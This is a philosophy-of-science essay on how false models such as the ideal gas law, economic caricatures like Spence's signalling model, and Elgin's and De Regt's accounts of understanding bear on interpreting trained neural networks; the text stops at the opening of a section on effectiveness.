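# Understanding through False Models, and Whether It Can Guide the Interpretation of Neural Networks

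## What it means to understand something through a false model

Scientists often explain complicated systems with models that they know to be false. Physicists derive the behaviour of gases by assuming that particles never interact, and economists explain wages by assuming that workers and employers calculate perfectly. The philosophers of science Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt have argued, in different ways, that such models can give genuine understanding, and that their false parts contribute to it. Their opponents reply that only the true parts of a model explain anything. The dispute now bears on artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, because researchers trying to work out how a trained network operates also rely on models much simpler than the network. The system that a model's users want to understand is called its target.

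### Understanding, facts and truth

A person can know many facts about something without understanding it. A hiker may know that air pressure is low on a mountain, that water boils at a lower temperature there, and that potatoes take longer to cook, without seeing how these facts are connected. The hiker begins to understand when they see that the low pressure lets the water boil at a lower temperature, and that the cooler water cooks the potatoes more slowly. They can then work out what a pressure cooker would do, which they could not do from the separate facts alone. Understanding also comes in degrees, and one hiker can understand this better than another who knows all the same facts.

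Philosophers distinguish understanding why something happens from understanding a whole subject, which they call objectual understanding. One explanation is enough to understand why potatoes cook slowly at altitude, but understanding thermodynamics requires grasping how its many explanations fit together, and it can survive some peripheral mistakes. A false claim seems to do more damage within a single explanation. Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, grant that it sounds nearly incoherent to say that a house burned down because of faulty wiring when the wiring was not faulty. But they suspect that this is a rule of everyday speech, and that scientific explanations, which regularly contain deliberate falsehoods, need not follow it.

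An account of understanding is factive if it requires the claims that carry the understanding, or at least the central ones, to be true. A nonfactive account allows understanding to rest in part on claims that people know to be false. Doyle and colleagues give the second view a precise form. They call the thing to be understood the object, and whatever provides the understanding its basis. Non-factivism is then the thesis that for at least one claim p and one object x, three conditions hold together:

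1. p is false (the Falsehood Condition).
2. Accepting p provides understanding of x (the Provision Condition).
3. Neither giving up p nor accepting something more accurate in its place would provide a better understanding of x (the Parity Condition).

The third condition causes most of the difficulty. Copernicus believed that the planets move in circles. This belief was false but gave him some understanding of planetary motion, so it meets the first two conditions. It fails the third because Kepler's ellipses are more accurate and give a better understanding. Such cases are consistent with what Doyle and colleagues call quasi-factivism, the view that whenever a falsehood provides understanding, dropping or correcting it would provide more. A strict factivist would allow no false basis for understanding at all, but Doyle and colleagues know of no philosopher of understanding who holds this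 view about the ideal gas law, the example the two sides have debated most.

The thesis requires only that a falsehood do as well as its more accurate rivals, and a single case would establish it. Establishing non-factivism would therefore settle little about any other false model, which would need its own argument. The thesis also does not require anyone to be mistaken. Doyle and colleagues distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which means using it as a premise for some purpose. A physicist who knows that the particles in a gas interact cannot rationally believe that they do not, but can rationally use that claim in a derivation to see what follows.

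### The ideal gas

The ideal gas law relates four quantities that one can measure on a body of gas:

PV = nRT

In the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas in moles, T the absolute temperature, and R a constant that is the same for every gas. Halving the volume of a fixed amount of gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. The law and its derivation illustrate three different ways a description can fail to match what it describes.

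An abstraction leaves out details of its target. The ideal gas law, for example, leaves out the colour of the gas, the shape of the vessel and even the molecules. Leaving something out does not in itself make a description wrong. In *Models and Modelling in Economics*, a survey of how philosophers use these terms, Morgan and Knuuttila (2008) report Nancy Cartwright's view that it makes no sense to ask how far an abstraction departs from the truth. An approximation describes its target inexactly. Real gases at low density and high temperature come close to obeying the law but do not obey it exactly. An idealization deliberately misdescribes its target through an assumption that its users know to be false, such as the assumption behind the gas law that the particles do not interact.

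Morgan and Knuuttila remark that no two commentators use "idealization" in the same way. In *Approximation and Idealization*, Norton (2012) proposes reserving the word for a second system whose properties describe the target inexactly. He would therefore call the imaginary gas itself the idealization. The difference is slight here, because assuming that real particles do not interact means treating the real gas as if it were the imaginary one.

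What the assumption contributes becomes clear from the derivation, which Doyle and colleagues set out step by step. Statistical mechanics, the theory that derives the bulk properties of matter from its particles, starts with a sum over every state that the gas could be in:

Z = Σ e^(−E/kT)

Here E is the energy of a state and k is Boltzmann's constant, so states of higher energy contribute less to Z. If the gas has N identical particles and none affects any other, its energy is the sum of the particles' energies, and Z splits into a product of N sums, one for each particle. Each sum is proportional to V, because doubling the volume doubles the number of places a particle can be. Z is therefore proportional to V^N, and ln Z is N ln V plus terms that don't depend on V. Pressure equals kT times the rate at which ln Z changes with volume. That rate is N/V, so PV = NkT, which is the ideal gas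 law because Nk equals nR.

If the particles interact, this derivation fails at its first line, because the energy depends on where all the particles are at once and Z no longer splits into one factor per particle. Even a gas that obeys the law cannot satisfy the no-interaction assumption exactly, because its particles must interact a little to reach equilibrium, and without equilibrium its temperature and pressure are not well defined.

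In the terms of Doyle and colleagues, the gas law is the object, the thing the physicist wants to understand, and the false assumption belongs to the basis. The law makes no claim about particles, so it cannot be false about them.

Assuming that the particles do not interact makes the calculation shorter, which Doyle and colleagues count in the assumption's favour because it keeps the main physical factors in view. They also argue that, by setting the interactions to zero and still recovering the law, the derivation shows vividly that interactions make no difference to how pressure, volume and temperature are related in a thin, hot gas. The assumption has also proved useful elsewhere. Treating liquid helium-4 as a gas of non-interacting quantum particles badly misdescribes the liquid, but the resulting theory predicts a transition to a new phase at 3.3 kelvin. Experimenters find such a transition,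 to a superfluid, at 2.17 kelvin. The predicted temperature is about 50% too high, but the model correctly predicts that the phase exists. More accurate equations for gases are available, and the Parity Condition depends on whether they improve anyone's understanding of the ideal gas law.

### Caricature

Ignoring the interactions between particles in a thin gas does little harm, because they hardly affect the result. Economists, however, routinely ignore things that matter a great deal. In *Economic Models* (1978), the philosopher Gibbard and the economist Varian asked how a model could help anyone understand a situation when its assumptions are false of that situation, and concluded that it could do so in two quite different ways.

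They use "model" to mean a story with an exact logical structure. The theory of the firm, for example, is a story about firms, prices and profits in general. Until somebody applies it to a particular case, such as General Motors and the cars it makes, it is neither true nor false, and we can't ask how far its assumptions are from the truth.

Economists sometimes hope that a model's assumptions are close enough to the truth to bring its conclusions close to the truth too. This is approximation, which Gibbard and Varian state in the form of a mathematical limit. Given a required accuracy ε for the conclusions, the economist hypothesizes that the assumptions are accurate to some degree δ, and that in any possible situation where they are accurate to δ, the conclusions are accurate to ε. The hypothesis covers any possible situation because economists want to know what people would do if circumstances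 changed. A model's past success is no reason to trust it in new circumstances unless the accuracy of its conclusions is connected to the accuracy of its assumptions. On one reading, Milton Friedman disagrees, holding that only the accuracy of the conclusions matters and that the assumptions can be as wild as one likes.

A caricature is a model whose assumptions exaggerate or isolate some feature of the target. Gibbard and Varian write that how closely the assumptions fit the target is "not an important consideration in the design of the model". They compare such a model to a cartoonist's drawing, which may bring out something about a face that a photograph does not.

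A more accurate model can be a worse explanation. It gives every factor its real share in the outcome, so a factor with a modest share is hard to pick out from the rest. For example, finding the cheapest shop takes effort, and shops may set their prices to make money both from customers who make that effort and from those who don't. A realistic model would have to include the many reasons people shop where they do and the many ways they hear about prices, and it would be hard to tell how much of the spread in prices came from customers' ignorance. Steven Salop and Joseph Stiglitz instead imagined customers who either pay to learn which shop is cheapest or pick a shop at random. To study transfers of income between generations, such as social security, Paul Samuelson imagined a population of identical people who live for two periods, working in the first and retired in the second.

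Such stories need some justification before anyone draws conclusions from them about actual shops or pensions. Gibbard and Varian offer robustness, which means that a conclusion still holds when its false assumptions are replaced with different ones. The theorist caricatures the same complicated piece of reality in a second, quite dissimilar way and checks whether the conclusion still follows. For instance, economists usually assume that firms maximise their profits perfectly. In other models firms make imperfect decisions and the less fit ones die out, and in the long run the industry behaves much like one made up of perfect maximisers. If the conclusion holds in both kinds of model, it does not depend on how clever the managers are, and it no longer matters how accurately either model describes them.

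Gibbard and Varian admit that the line between approximation and caricature is not sharp, since a caricature may also be a very rough approximation. They locate the difference in the investigator's intentions. Someone making an approximation distorts as little as simplicity permits, while someone making a caricature distorts in order to bring something out. The same equations can therefore serve as an approximation in one study and a caricature in another, so poor fit could be a serious objection to the first study but may be irrelevant to the second.

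### Education as a signal

Another of Gibbard and Varian's examples concerns why employers tend to pay graduates more than other people. College may teach useful skills, and a degree may also signal that someone would have done the job well anyway. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, isolated the second effect with an example in which education has no influence on productivity. Gibbard and Varian stress that he did not suppose this to be even roughly true. But because education does not make anyone more productive in the example, any extra pay that educated workers still receive must come from signalling.

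His labour market has two types of worker. Those in Group I produce 1 unit of value and those in Group II produce 2. An employer cannot tell them apart when hiring, but can see how much education, y, each has. Education costs a Group I worker y and a Group II worker y/2, in money and effort together. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least t units of education produces 2 and that everyone else produces 1, and pays accordingly. Then nobody has a reason to buy any amount other than 0 or t. A Group I worker ends up with 2 − t by buying t units and 1 by buying none, so buys none if t is greater than 1. A Group II worker ends up with 2 − t/2 by buying t units and 1 by buying none, so buys t if t is less than 2. If t is between 1 and 2, then, the more productive workers buy education, the others do not, and experience confirms the employer's belief.

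The education adds nothing to output, although it pays those who buy it. If the groups are equally large, everyone would be better off without it, because the employer would then pay every worker the average, 1.5. With signalling, Group I workers get 1, and Group II workers are left with 2 − t/2, which is less than 1.5 because t is greater than 1.

Now let education do a little good. Suppose that each unit adds a small amount g to the output of whoever has it, and that pay rises to match. A Group I worker now stays out if 1 is greater than 2 + gt − t, and a Group II worker buys if 2 + gt − t/2 is greater than 1. As long as g is below one half, so that education does not pay for itself in extra output, the thresholds that separate the groups are those for which

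1/(1 − g) < t < 2/(1 − 2g)

When g is 0.1, they range from about 1.11 to 2.5. The table compares the two versions for a threshold of 1.2 and groups of equal size.

| | Education adds nothing | Each unit adds 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds that separate the groups | 1 to 2 | about 1.11 to 2.5 |
| Cost of education to a Group II worker | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| What that education adds to output | 0 | 0.12 |
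| Group II worker's pay after that cost | 1.4 | 1.52 |
| Group I worker's pay | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone's pay if nobody had education | 1.5 | 1.5 |

After the change, education still sorts the workers and is still wasteful, since a Group II worker spends 0.6 on education that adds only 0.12 to output. But the exact range of thresholds changes, and it is no longer true that everyone loses. Group II workers now come out slightly ahead, with 1.52 against the 1.5 they would get without education. Group II also gains for any g above zero, however small, at the lowest thresholds that still separate the groups. One has to test each conclusion of a caricature separately, because a change that preserves one may overturn another.

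Spence himself said that his argument does not require education to be unproductive, but that if education is too productive for its cost, everyone will invest in it heavily and it may cease to be a signal. In the version above, this happens once a unit of education adds as much as it costs a Group I worker, because no threshold will then keep Group I out. Loosening the link between ability and the cost of schooling does more to weaken the conclusion about waste. Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, describes a model in which education is productive and this link can be close or loose. If ability follows cost exactly, everyone gets too much education, as before, but if it follows only loosely, some able people with high schooling costs get too little, and the shortfall can be large.

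Russell Dancy, who commented on Gibbard and Varian in the same symposium, thought they had answered an objection nobody was making. The critics they mention, Martin Hollis and Edward Nell, build models of their own and do not need to hear that models select and simplify. According to Dancy, these critics objected that the standard models of economics were "not selective but fictional".

This view has considerable merit, but the definition of a caricature doesn't guarantee that an economic model exaggerates a feature that really exists, as a cartoonist does when enlarging a politician's nose. Morgan and Knuuttila describe cases in which the modeller seems to add a feature instead of enlarging one. To assume that economic man has perfect information, for example, a modeller has to decide what such a person would be like. On one interpretation, he has no need to reason at all, and the economist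 Frank Knight later likened him to a slot machine. Trying a second caricature doesn't help if it contains the same invention, which is likely when, as Morgan and Knuuttila observe, both are variants of the same earlier model.

Data may not settle the matter either. Spence's later paper compares the signalling model with a rival in which differences in output come entirely from education, and his original numbers can illustrate the problem. Suppose that the two groups are equally able, that education comes only as a complete course of t units, with t between 1 and 2 and costs as before, and that the course raises anybody's output from 1 to 2. Group II workers will buy the course, because it costs them less than the 1 unit they gain, and Group I workers will not. Pay is again 2 for the educated and 1 for the rest. An observer who records schooling and pay will see the same results as in the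 signalling market, but here the education is worth its cost and nobody buys too much. The two markets differ in what a Group I worker would produce with an education, 1 in the signalling market and 2 in the other, and no Group I worker has one. Robustness can show what signalling would do wherever it operates, but finding out whether it operates in an actual labour market requires evidence about people whose schooling differs from what the model predicts they would choose.

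### Neural networks as targets

A trained neural network is an unusual subject for a false model, because a complete and exact description of it already exists. The network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple steps. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them little by little until the outputs are good enough, and after that they normally stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers it computes along the way from a particular input, so they change with every input. For example, a single neuron might receive 2 and 3, multiply them by weights of 0.5 and −1, add the results to get −2, and pass on an activation of 0, because it replaces any negative number with zero.

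Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the results of earlier ones. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of activations for each token at each layer. Components called attention heads carry information from one token to another. If a sentence contains "pianist" and later "she", a head may copy information from the position of "pianist" to the position of "she".

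A feature is a property of the input that researchers think a network represents, such as redness in an image or a positive tone in a review. They often look for it as a direction in the activations, meaning a pattern across many neurons that can be present more or less strongly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers who study the mechanisms inside trained networks also use "feature" for the pattern itself. They recommend a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the content of a representation, which is the redness, and its vehicle, which is whatever inside the network stands for redness. Evidence about what a network represents may leave open how it represents it, and vice versa.

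Anyone who downloads a network with published weights can run it and get its output for any input. No model of the network could be more accurate. But the same person may have no idea why the network produced a given output, which of its billions of weights mattered, or, without running it again, what it would do with a somewhat different input. The weights are like the hiker's separate facts, only far more numerous. Similarly, someone could study an accurate table of the position and speed of every particle in a gas for years without noticing that PV = nRT.

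Williams and colleagues point out that a network's obvious parts, such as neurons, weights and attention heads, often have no clear role of their own. These parts therefore make poor units of explanation, so researchers look for coarser or more spread-out ones, such as features. Researchers who describe a network this way leave out a great deal, and often treat what remains as tidier than it is.

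Researchers who study neural networks have one large advantage over the observer of Spence's labour market, who could not see what an uneducated worker would have produced with an education. These researchers can change an activation, let the calculation continue, and see the result, so they can examine cases that never arise on their own.

Understanding a network is also different from using a network to understand something else, and both differ from the question of whether the network itself understands anything. Suppose a network trained on medical scans predicts which patients will develop a disease. Doctors may learn from its success that the scans contain early signs of the disease, even if they have little idea how the network detects them. Someone who works out every step by which a small network adds two numbers may learn nothing new about addition. The target is the disease in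 the first case and the network in the second, and a correct explanation of one can be useless for understanding the other. If the network turns out to rely on the typeface that one hospital prints in the corner of its scans, a correct account of the network has to mention the typeface, even though it is not part of the disease.

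## Elgin: how a distortion can reveal a real pattern

Scientists expect to replace their current models with better ones, but they also expect to keep using models that misdescribe things. Catherine Elgin thinks most theories of knowledge cannot make sense of this, because under those theories a claim must be true to be acceptable. She calls this view veritism. If it were right, much of the best current science would be unacceptable.

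Elgin's alternative relies on what she calls felicitous falsehoods. Colombo, reviewing her 2017 book *True Enough*, quotes her definition of one as "an inaccurate representation whose inaccuracy does not undermine its epistemic function". This definition requires only that the inaccuracy be harmless, which many of her opponents could accept. Michael Strevens, for instance, allows models to be false about factors that make no difference to the outcome. But in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) goes further and claims that good models reveal hidden aspects of their targets because they are inaccurate. Her argument begins with how samples work.

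### What a paint chip shows

Following the philosopher R. I. G. Hughes, Elgin divides the use of a model into three steps. A physicist first lets the model stand for something, such as the gas in a particular cylinder. They then reason by the model's rules and find that halving the volume doubles the pressure. Finally, they attribute some of what they found to the real gas and expect its pressure to double when its volume is halved. They leave out the model's assumption that particles exert no forces on one another, because they know this is false of the real gas.

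Elgin uses exemplification, the relation between a sample and what it is a sample of, to explain which features of a model carry over to its target. A paint chip, for example, is a piece of card that a shop hands out to show a colour. Potochnik, in another review of *True Enough*, separates two conditions. The chip must have the colour, and it must refer to the colour by having it. A green bookmark may have exactly the same colour as a chip and still not be a sample of anything, because it meets only the first condition. Similarly, the chip is small and flat, but it is not a sample of smallness or flatness because it does not refer to them.

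A sample can therefore differ from its target in any respect that it does not exemplify. Diagrams of the Earth's orbit usually show an obvious oval, but the real ellipse is only about one part in 7,000 longer than it is wide, so an accurate drawing would look like a circle. Elgin points out that such a diagram exemplifies the orbit's being an ellipse, but not its proportions. A reader can correctly learn from the diagram that the orbit is an ellipse with the sun at one focus, but would get a badly wrong answer by measuring it to find the Earth's distance from the sun in January.

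Some models add things the target does not contain. James Clerk Maxwell pictured the electromagnetic field as rotating vortices with small idle wheels between them. He did not think the field contained wheels, but they let him apply to electricity and magnetism a structure of relations that physicists already understood in machines. On Elgin's account, an invention like this does no harm as long as nobody attributes it to the target. The same condition applies to an economist's perfectly informed consumer.

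The comparison of models with samples has a weak point. A paint chip is green, but an ideal gas does not exist, so it has no pressure to share with anything. Potochnik wonders whether models always have the features they are meant to exemplify. The difficulty seems manageable for the ideal gas, since its equation can have the same form as the relation between quantities that people measure in a real gas. The model and the real gas then share a mathematical pattern.

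### Water dripping from a tap

When water drips from a tap, the thread of water above the falling drop gets thinner until it breaks. The Navier–Stokes equations, the general equations of fluid flow, are too hard to solve for the whole process. Close to the break, however, the thread is much longer than it is wide, so physicists treat it as a vertical line, which gives them a one-dimensional problem they can solve. They also ignore gravity, because its effect there is tiny compared with those of surface tension, viscosity and inertia. The length and width of the breaking region both shrink towards zero, so the shape there does not depend on how much water is hanging from the tap. This is why different liquids, dripping in different circumstances, have the same shape at the breaking point.

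Elgin takes this example from Potochnik, who got it from Robert Batterman, and asks what would happen if somebody managed to solve the full equations. They would know the exact shape of one drip at every instant, with the effects of gravity and nozzle size included. But the solution would not tell them that gravity had made no difference to the final shape, or that another liquid would break in the same way. Elgin concludes that scientists not only may but should leave such details out.

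Elgin is right that one accurate solution would not show which of its ingredients mattered. But someone who could solve the full equations could do so repeatedly, for different liquids and with gravity switched off, and could notice that the shape at the break stayed the same. The calculation without gravity is itself a false model of a tap, as Elgin might reply, but here its value comes from comparing it with an accurate one.

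### An infinite population

Biologists often assume that a species has infinitely many members. Elgin argues that this false assumption helps because it removes genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is from one generation to the next.

Many genes come in different versions, called alleles. Each individual carries two copies of a gene, so a population of N individuals carries 2N copies. Suppose that a fraction p of them are allele A, and that the next generation's copies are a random draw from this one's. The number of A copies then varies like the number of heads in 2N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The standard deviation of the change in A's frequency, which measures the typical size of a chance change, is

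√(p(1 − p)/2N)

When p is 0.5, this is 0.05 for a population of 50 and 0.005 for a population of 5,000. In the smaller population, A can easily fall from 50% to 45% of the copies in one generation by chance. These random changes shrink as N grows, and assuming that N is infinite sets them to zero.

Now suppose parents pass on copies of A 4% more often than copies of the other allele. In an infinite population, the frequency of A rises from 0.5 to 0.52/1.02, or about 0.51, and keeps rising every generation. The table shows how drift affects finite populations that also start at 0.5.

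| | N = 50 | N = 5,000 | N infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the chance change in one generation | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Probability that A becomes rarer in one generation despite its 4% advantage | about 38% | about 2% | 0 |
| Standard deviation after 100 generations if A has no advantage | about 0.40 | about 0.05 | 0 |

Someone who watched a population of 50 for one generation could hardly tell that A had an advantage, because A would become rarer more than a third of the time. The infinite population isolates the effect of the advantage. The Hardy–Weinberg model, a standard starting point in population genetics, also removes selection, migration and mutation, so the frequency of A does not change. The model gives the contribution of one factor, the reshuffling of alleles in reproduction, to which the other factors can be added. Biologists do not expect it to give the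 actual distribution of alleles, as Elgin (2020) explains in *Replies*, her answers to her critics.

The bottom row of the table shows where the same assumption misleads. Chance changes accumulate, and after 100 generations a population of 5,000 has typically drifted as far as a population of 50 drifts in one. By then more than two in five populations of 50 will have lost one of the two alleles. Rare alleles can disappear much sooner. If only one of the 100 copies in a population of 50 is A, there is about a 35% chance that A will vanish in the next generation, even with its 4% advantage, whereas in an infinite population it never vanishes. Assuming an infinite population would therefore mislead a conservationist who wants to know how quickly the last 50 members of a species will lose their genetic variety.

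### True enough for what?

In Tanner's interview *Understanding in Science and Elsewhere*, Elgin says that a model is true enough when its inaccuracies do not matter for the work it is doing. De Regt (2018) observes in his review of *True Enough* that nobody can judge this without knowing the purpose and the context. A biologist can treat a population of 5,000 as infinite when studying one generation of selection, but not when studying the loss of rare alleles. Elgin's own example is the market for cars. An economist who wants to explain total sales can treat buyers as perfectly rational because their individual quirks cancel out, but a psychologist who wants to know why teenage boys like flashy cars would be leaving out what they were trying to study.

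Potochnik objects that the standard also varies within a single model. The Lotka–Volterra model uses two equations to describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together. It assumes that predators have limitless appetites, which researchers accept even though it is false of every predator. It also assumes that the prey would multiply exponentially without predators, and the model is of little use for studying a species unless this is roughly true of it. Elgin calls the whole model a felicitous falsehood and, according to Potochnik, has no way to distinguish the two assumptions.

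This is a fair criticism of the label, and it also applies to the population example, where N can be wildly wrong but the 4% has to be nearly right. Elgin can partly answer it by appealing to exemplification, since the target must have the features that the model exemplifies but need not have the model's other features. But this answer comes close to restoring the requirement that a model be true about the features that matter.

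### Accepting without believing

Elgin wants people to accept felicitous falsehoods without believing them. To accept a claim, in her sense, is to be willing and able to use it in inference or action when one's aim is to understand something. Doyle and colleagues draw a similar distinction for the physicist who assumes that particles do not interact. Elgin also draws it because scientists use models that contradict each other. They treat the nucleus of an atom as a drop of liquid for some problems and as a rigid shell for others. Accepting both models avoids the contradiction of believing both, because it only means adopting two policies, each for its own range of problems.

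If acceptance does not require belief, something else has to prevent people from accepting whatever they like. Elgin's safeguard applies to whole bodies of commitments, which include methods and standards of evidence as well as claims and models. The parts must be reasonable in light of one another, and the whole must be at least as reasonable as any available alternative, given what people accepted beforehand. She calls this state reflective equilibrium. It requires more than coherence, because the parts of a conspiracy theory may also support one another well, as she says in a summary of her book *True Enough* (2017) for the blog Imperfect Cognitions. She told Tanner that hardly any scientific theory is as coherent as Anthony Trollope's novel *Barchester Towers*.

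So Elgin also requires that the theory as a whole be able to fail a test. Everyone knows that no population is infinite, so biologists have no reason to test that assumption by itself. But they can combine it with measured survival rates, predict how common an allele will be in ten generations, and check the prediction by counting. If the prediction fails, they have to change something, possibly the assumption of an infinite population. Baumberger and Brun, who are sympathetic to Elgin, add that enough of the commitments must have some credibility that doesn't depend on how well they fit with the rest.

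Potochnik doubts that even a looser demand for consistency suits real science. The ideal gas law assumes that there are no forces between molecules and van der Waals's equation assumes that there are, yet scientists use both for the same gas. Elgin's account of acceptance as a policy answers this objection, provided that scientists know when to use each model. But that knowledge is not a felicitous falsehood, because a physicist who is wrong about where each model works will use the wrong equation.

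### Do models only make up for human limits?

Potochnik's *Idealization and Many Aims* argues that idealization's role in understanding separates understanding from truth to some degree, and her *Abandoning Veritism* (2026) places the burden of proof on those who insist on truth. She explains the need for idealized models by the enormous complexity of nature and the limits of human minds. Elgin accepts both points but thinks that emphasizing human limits makes models sound like crutches.

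Elgin first compares models to lenses. Glasses make up for a defect, but a microscope lets people see what no human eye could see unaided. Potochnik could say that microscopes are useful only because human eyes are poor at seeing small things, and Elgin partly concedes this. She then turns to calculus, which let physicists calculate the speed of an accelerating object at a given instant. Nobody regards differential equations as an unfortunate necessity that a finished physics would do without, and Elgin thinks we should see models the same way.

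This comparison is weak because calculus is not false. Elgin needs to show that a mind without limits would still have a use for false models, and the drips are better evidence for that. The pattern they share is a fact about the world that separate descriptions of each drip leave out, so even an unlimited mind would have to look for it. But such a mind could find the pattern by comparing millions of accurate descriptions. Elgin seems to be right that there is more to understand than the details, and Potochnik seems to be right that people need false models to understand it because they cannot handle all the details at once. Elgin has to imagine somebody who has the full calculation for the tap and still misses the pattern, but anyone who downloads a neural network is already in that position.

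More accurate equations for gases give Elgin another argument. One of them, the virial equation, adds corrections for the forces between molecules:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

Without the corrections this is the ideal gas law, so a physicist could always use the longer equation and ignore any terms too small to matter. Elgin thinks this would be a mistake. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed a rule of conversation that people should not say more than the occasion requires, because listeners will assume the extra information is relevant. When another critic, Tamer Nawar, objected that this rule is about communication, Elgin replied that it is a good rule for communication because people also understand better without irrelevant information.

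If she is right, the ideal gas law can meet the Parity Condition of Doyle and colleagues, since replacing it with a more accurate law would not improve the physicist's understanding of how pressure, volume and temperature are related. This is plausible for a thin gas. But the corrections grow as the volume shrinks, so they also show when the simple law will fail, which the simple law alone does not. A physicist is therefore better off knowing both equations than either one alone.

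### Telling a felicitous falsehood from a mistake

Tanner asked Elgin how a scientist can know that they are working with a felicitous falsehood rather than a simple one. Elgin answered that they cannot. They can reasonably suspect it if, for example, the experiments work out, but the model may have worked for accidental reasons.

The old theory of caloric shows how serious this problem is. Its supporters held that heat is a weightless fluid that flows from hot things to cold ones and is never created or destroyed. The theory correctly predicts that mixing equal amounts of water at 20 and 60 degrees will produce water at 40. Elgin treats caloric as a failure, and says that a person can grasp a caloric explanation without understanding heat. Yet in the mixing experiment the theory has much in common with the falsehoods she counts as successes. It contains a fictional ingredient, like Maxwell's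 wheels, and it displays something real, since one body of water gains the heat that the other loses. Its failure when friction produces heat doesn't set it apart, because every felicitous falsehood breaks down somewhere.

Believers in caloric thought the fluid was real and expected the theory to hold everywhere. A teacher who uses the same model today, but only to show that heat is conserved in mixing problems, is arguably using a felicitous falsehood. If so, the difference lies less in the model than in whether its users know which of its features to attribute to the target and where the model stops applying.

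Elgin's definition requires that a felicitous falsehood give access to its target non-accidentally, so a run of correct predictions is not enough. Biologists can check this for the infinite population, because the more accurate formula for finite N shows how quickly the error disappears as N grows. Where no better model exists, researchers can still replace the false assumption with a different one, as Gibbard and Varian recommend, or test the model on cases unlike those that suggested it. These tests give better grounds for the suspicion that Elgin describes, but they cannot rule out luck.

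### Does a model need a key?

The philosophers Roman Frigg and James Nguyen think that Elgin gives up on truth too quickly. Her argument depends on models being false, and they are false only if people take them literally. Nobody takes a map literally. If two villages are 4 cm apart on a 1:50,000 map, readers use the scale to work out that the real distance is 2 km. Frigg and Nguyen propose that models also come with keys, which are rules for translating features of the model into claims about the target. Scientists seldom write these keys down, but students learn them as part of their training.

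The key for an infinite population translates "infinitely large" into "large enough for the effects of drift to be negligible". Once "negligible" is defined, this claim is either true or false of any actual population. In the example of the 4% advantage, it is roughly true of 5,000 individuals over one generation and false of 50. Frigg and Nguyen argue that a model with the right key yields truths, so it gives no reason to abandon veritism. They also find support in Elgin's own work, since she allows that a caricature with an enormous nose may be attributing nosiness to its subject rather than a big nose.

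Elgin concedes that she should have said only that models are not literally true, but she replies that figurative truths do not behave like literal ones. Any two literal truths can be joined into a third, but it is hard to see how the nucleus could be, even figuratively, both a liquid drop and a rigid shell. This is a good objection to calling the models themselves true, but a weaker one to the translated claims, because a proper key would turn each model into a limited statement about some of the nucleus's properties, and those statements could both be true.

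Her other main reply, which is harder to answer, is that models sometimes reveal things nobody expected, and that using a model well takes more than applying correlations one already knows. A key can cover some surprises, as when a walker learns from a map that two villages are closer than they had thought. But the model of liquid helium-4 as a gas of non-interacting particles has a transition to a new phase, and physicists could not have used any existing rule to decide whether this corresponded to a transition in the real liquid or was a product of the false assumption. They had to compare the model with experiments on helium, and so had to use the model before they had the whole key.

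## De Regt: understanding as skill in using an intelligible theory

The physicists who studied helium-4 had no rule for deciding which features of their model belonged to the real liquid, so they had to rely on their skill in using it. Henk de Regt thinks understanding consists in this kind of skill. On his account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can use a theory to predict how the target will behave. In *Scientific understanding*, De Regt (2015) rejects the usual realist view that understanding is a special sort of knowledge, which would make it factive. He argues that scientists often seem to understand things through models that are unrealistic or wholly fictional.

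### Seeing what follows without a calculation

Scientists can only use a theory in this way if it is intelligible to them, meaning that it has qualities that help them build models, such as being easy to picture. De Regt therefore says that they understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself.

De Regt takes his test for intelligibility from the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman. By this test, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognize its characteristic consequences qualitatively, "without performing exact calculations". The philosopher Chirimuuta (2020) quotes the test in full in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*.

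The kinetic theory represents a gas in a cylinder with a piston as a swarm of tiny particles that produce pressure by bouncing off the walls. Heating the gas makes the particles move faster. If the piston is locked, someone with this picture can say at once that the pressure will rise, because the particles hit the walls harder and more often. If the piston is free, it will slide outwards. If somebody pushes it in slowly and keeps the temperature steady, the particles will move no faster but will have less far to travel between the walls, so the pressure will also rise.

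Heating the gas from 300 to 330 kelvin makes the particles about 4.9% faster, so they hit the walls about 4.9% harder and 4.9% more often, and the pressure rises by 10%. Someone who knew only the equation PV = nRT could also work out the 10%. But they couldn't predict the result of pushing the piston in so quickly that no heat could escape, because the equation would then have two unknowns, the pressure and the temperature. Someone who used the kinetic picture could work out that the gas gets hotter, because a particle bounces off an approaching piston faster than it arrived, as a ball does off a swinging bat.

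De Regt and the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks contrast a theory with an oracle that predicts every observation perfectly but reveals nothing about its method. They deny that the oracle would be a scientific theory, because "we want to be able to grasp how the predictions are generated". A physicist with an oracle for gases could ask about the fast piston and learn that the gas gets hotter, but would have to ask again about the next case.

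### Skill is relative, but it is not a feeling

De Regt makes a theory's intelligibility depend on the abilities, background knowledge and beliefs of the scientists who use it, so the same theory can be intelligible to one person and not to another. A trained physicist who sees that ln Z contains the term N ln V knows immediately that the pressure will fall as the volume grows, while a beginner cannot tell this from the formula. Intelligibility can also change over time. Christiaan Huygens thought it absurd that bodies should attract each other across empty space, but later physicists used Newton's theory comfortably.

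Carl Hempel, one of the founders of the philosophy of explanation, considered understanding too subjective to matter much to the philosophy of science. De Regt's test avoids this objection because it has right and wrong answers. A student who says that a gas cools when compressed quickly fails the test, however sure they feel, and another student may pass without any feeling of insight. Passing depends on the student's education, as being able to read Japanese does, but not on how the student feels.

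However, a theory can pass this test even if its predictions are false, because people only have to see what follows from it. An experienced astrologer can say, without any calculation, what a certain position of Mars means for a marriage. Astrology is therefore intelligible to astrologers, and De Regt's account needs another condition to exclude it.

### Effectiveness instead of truth

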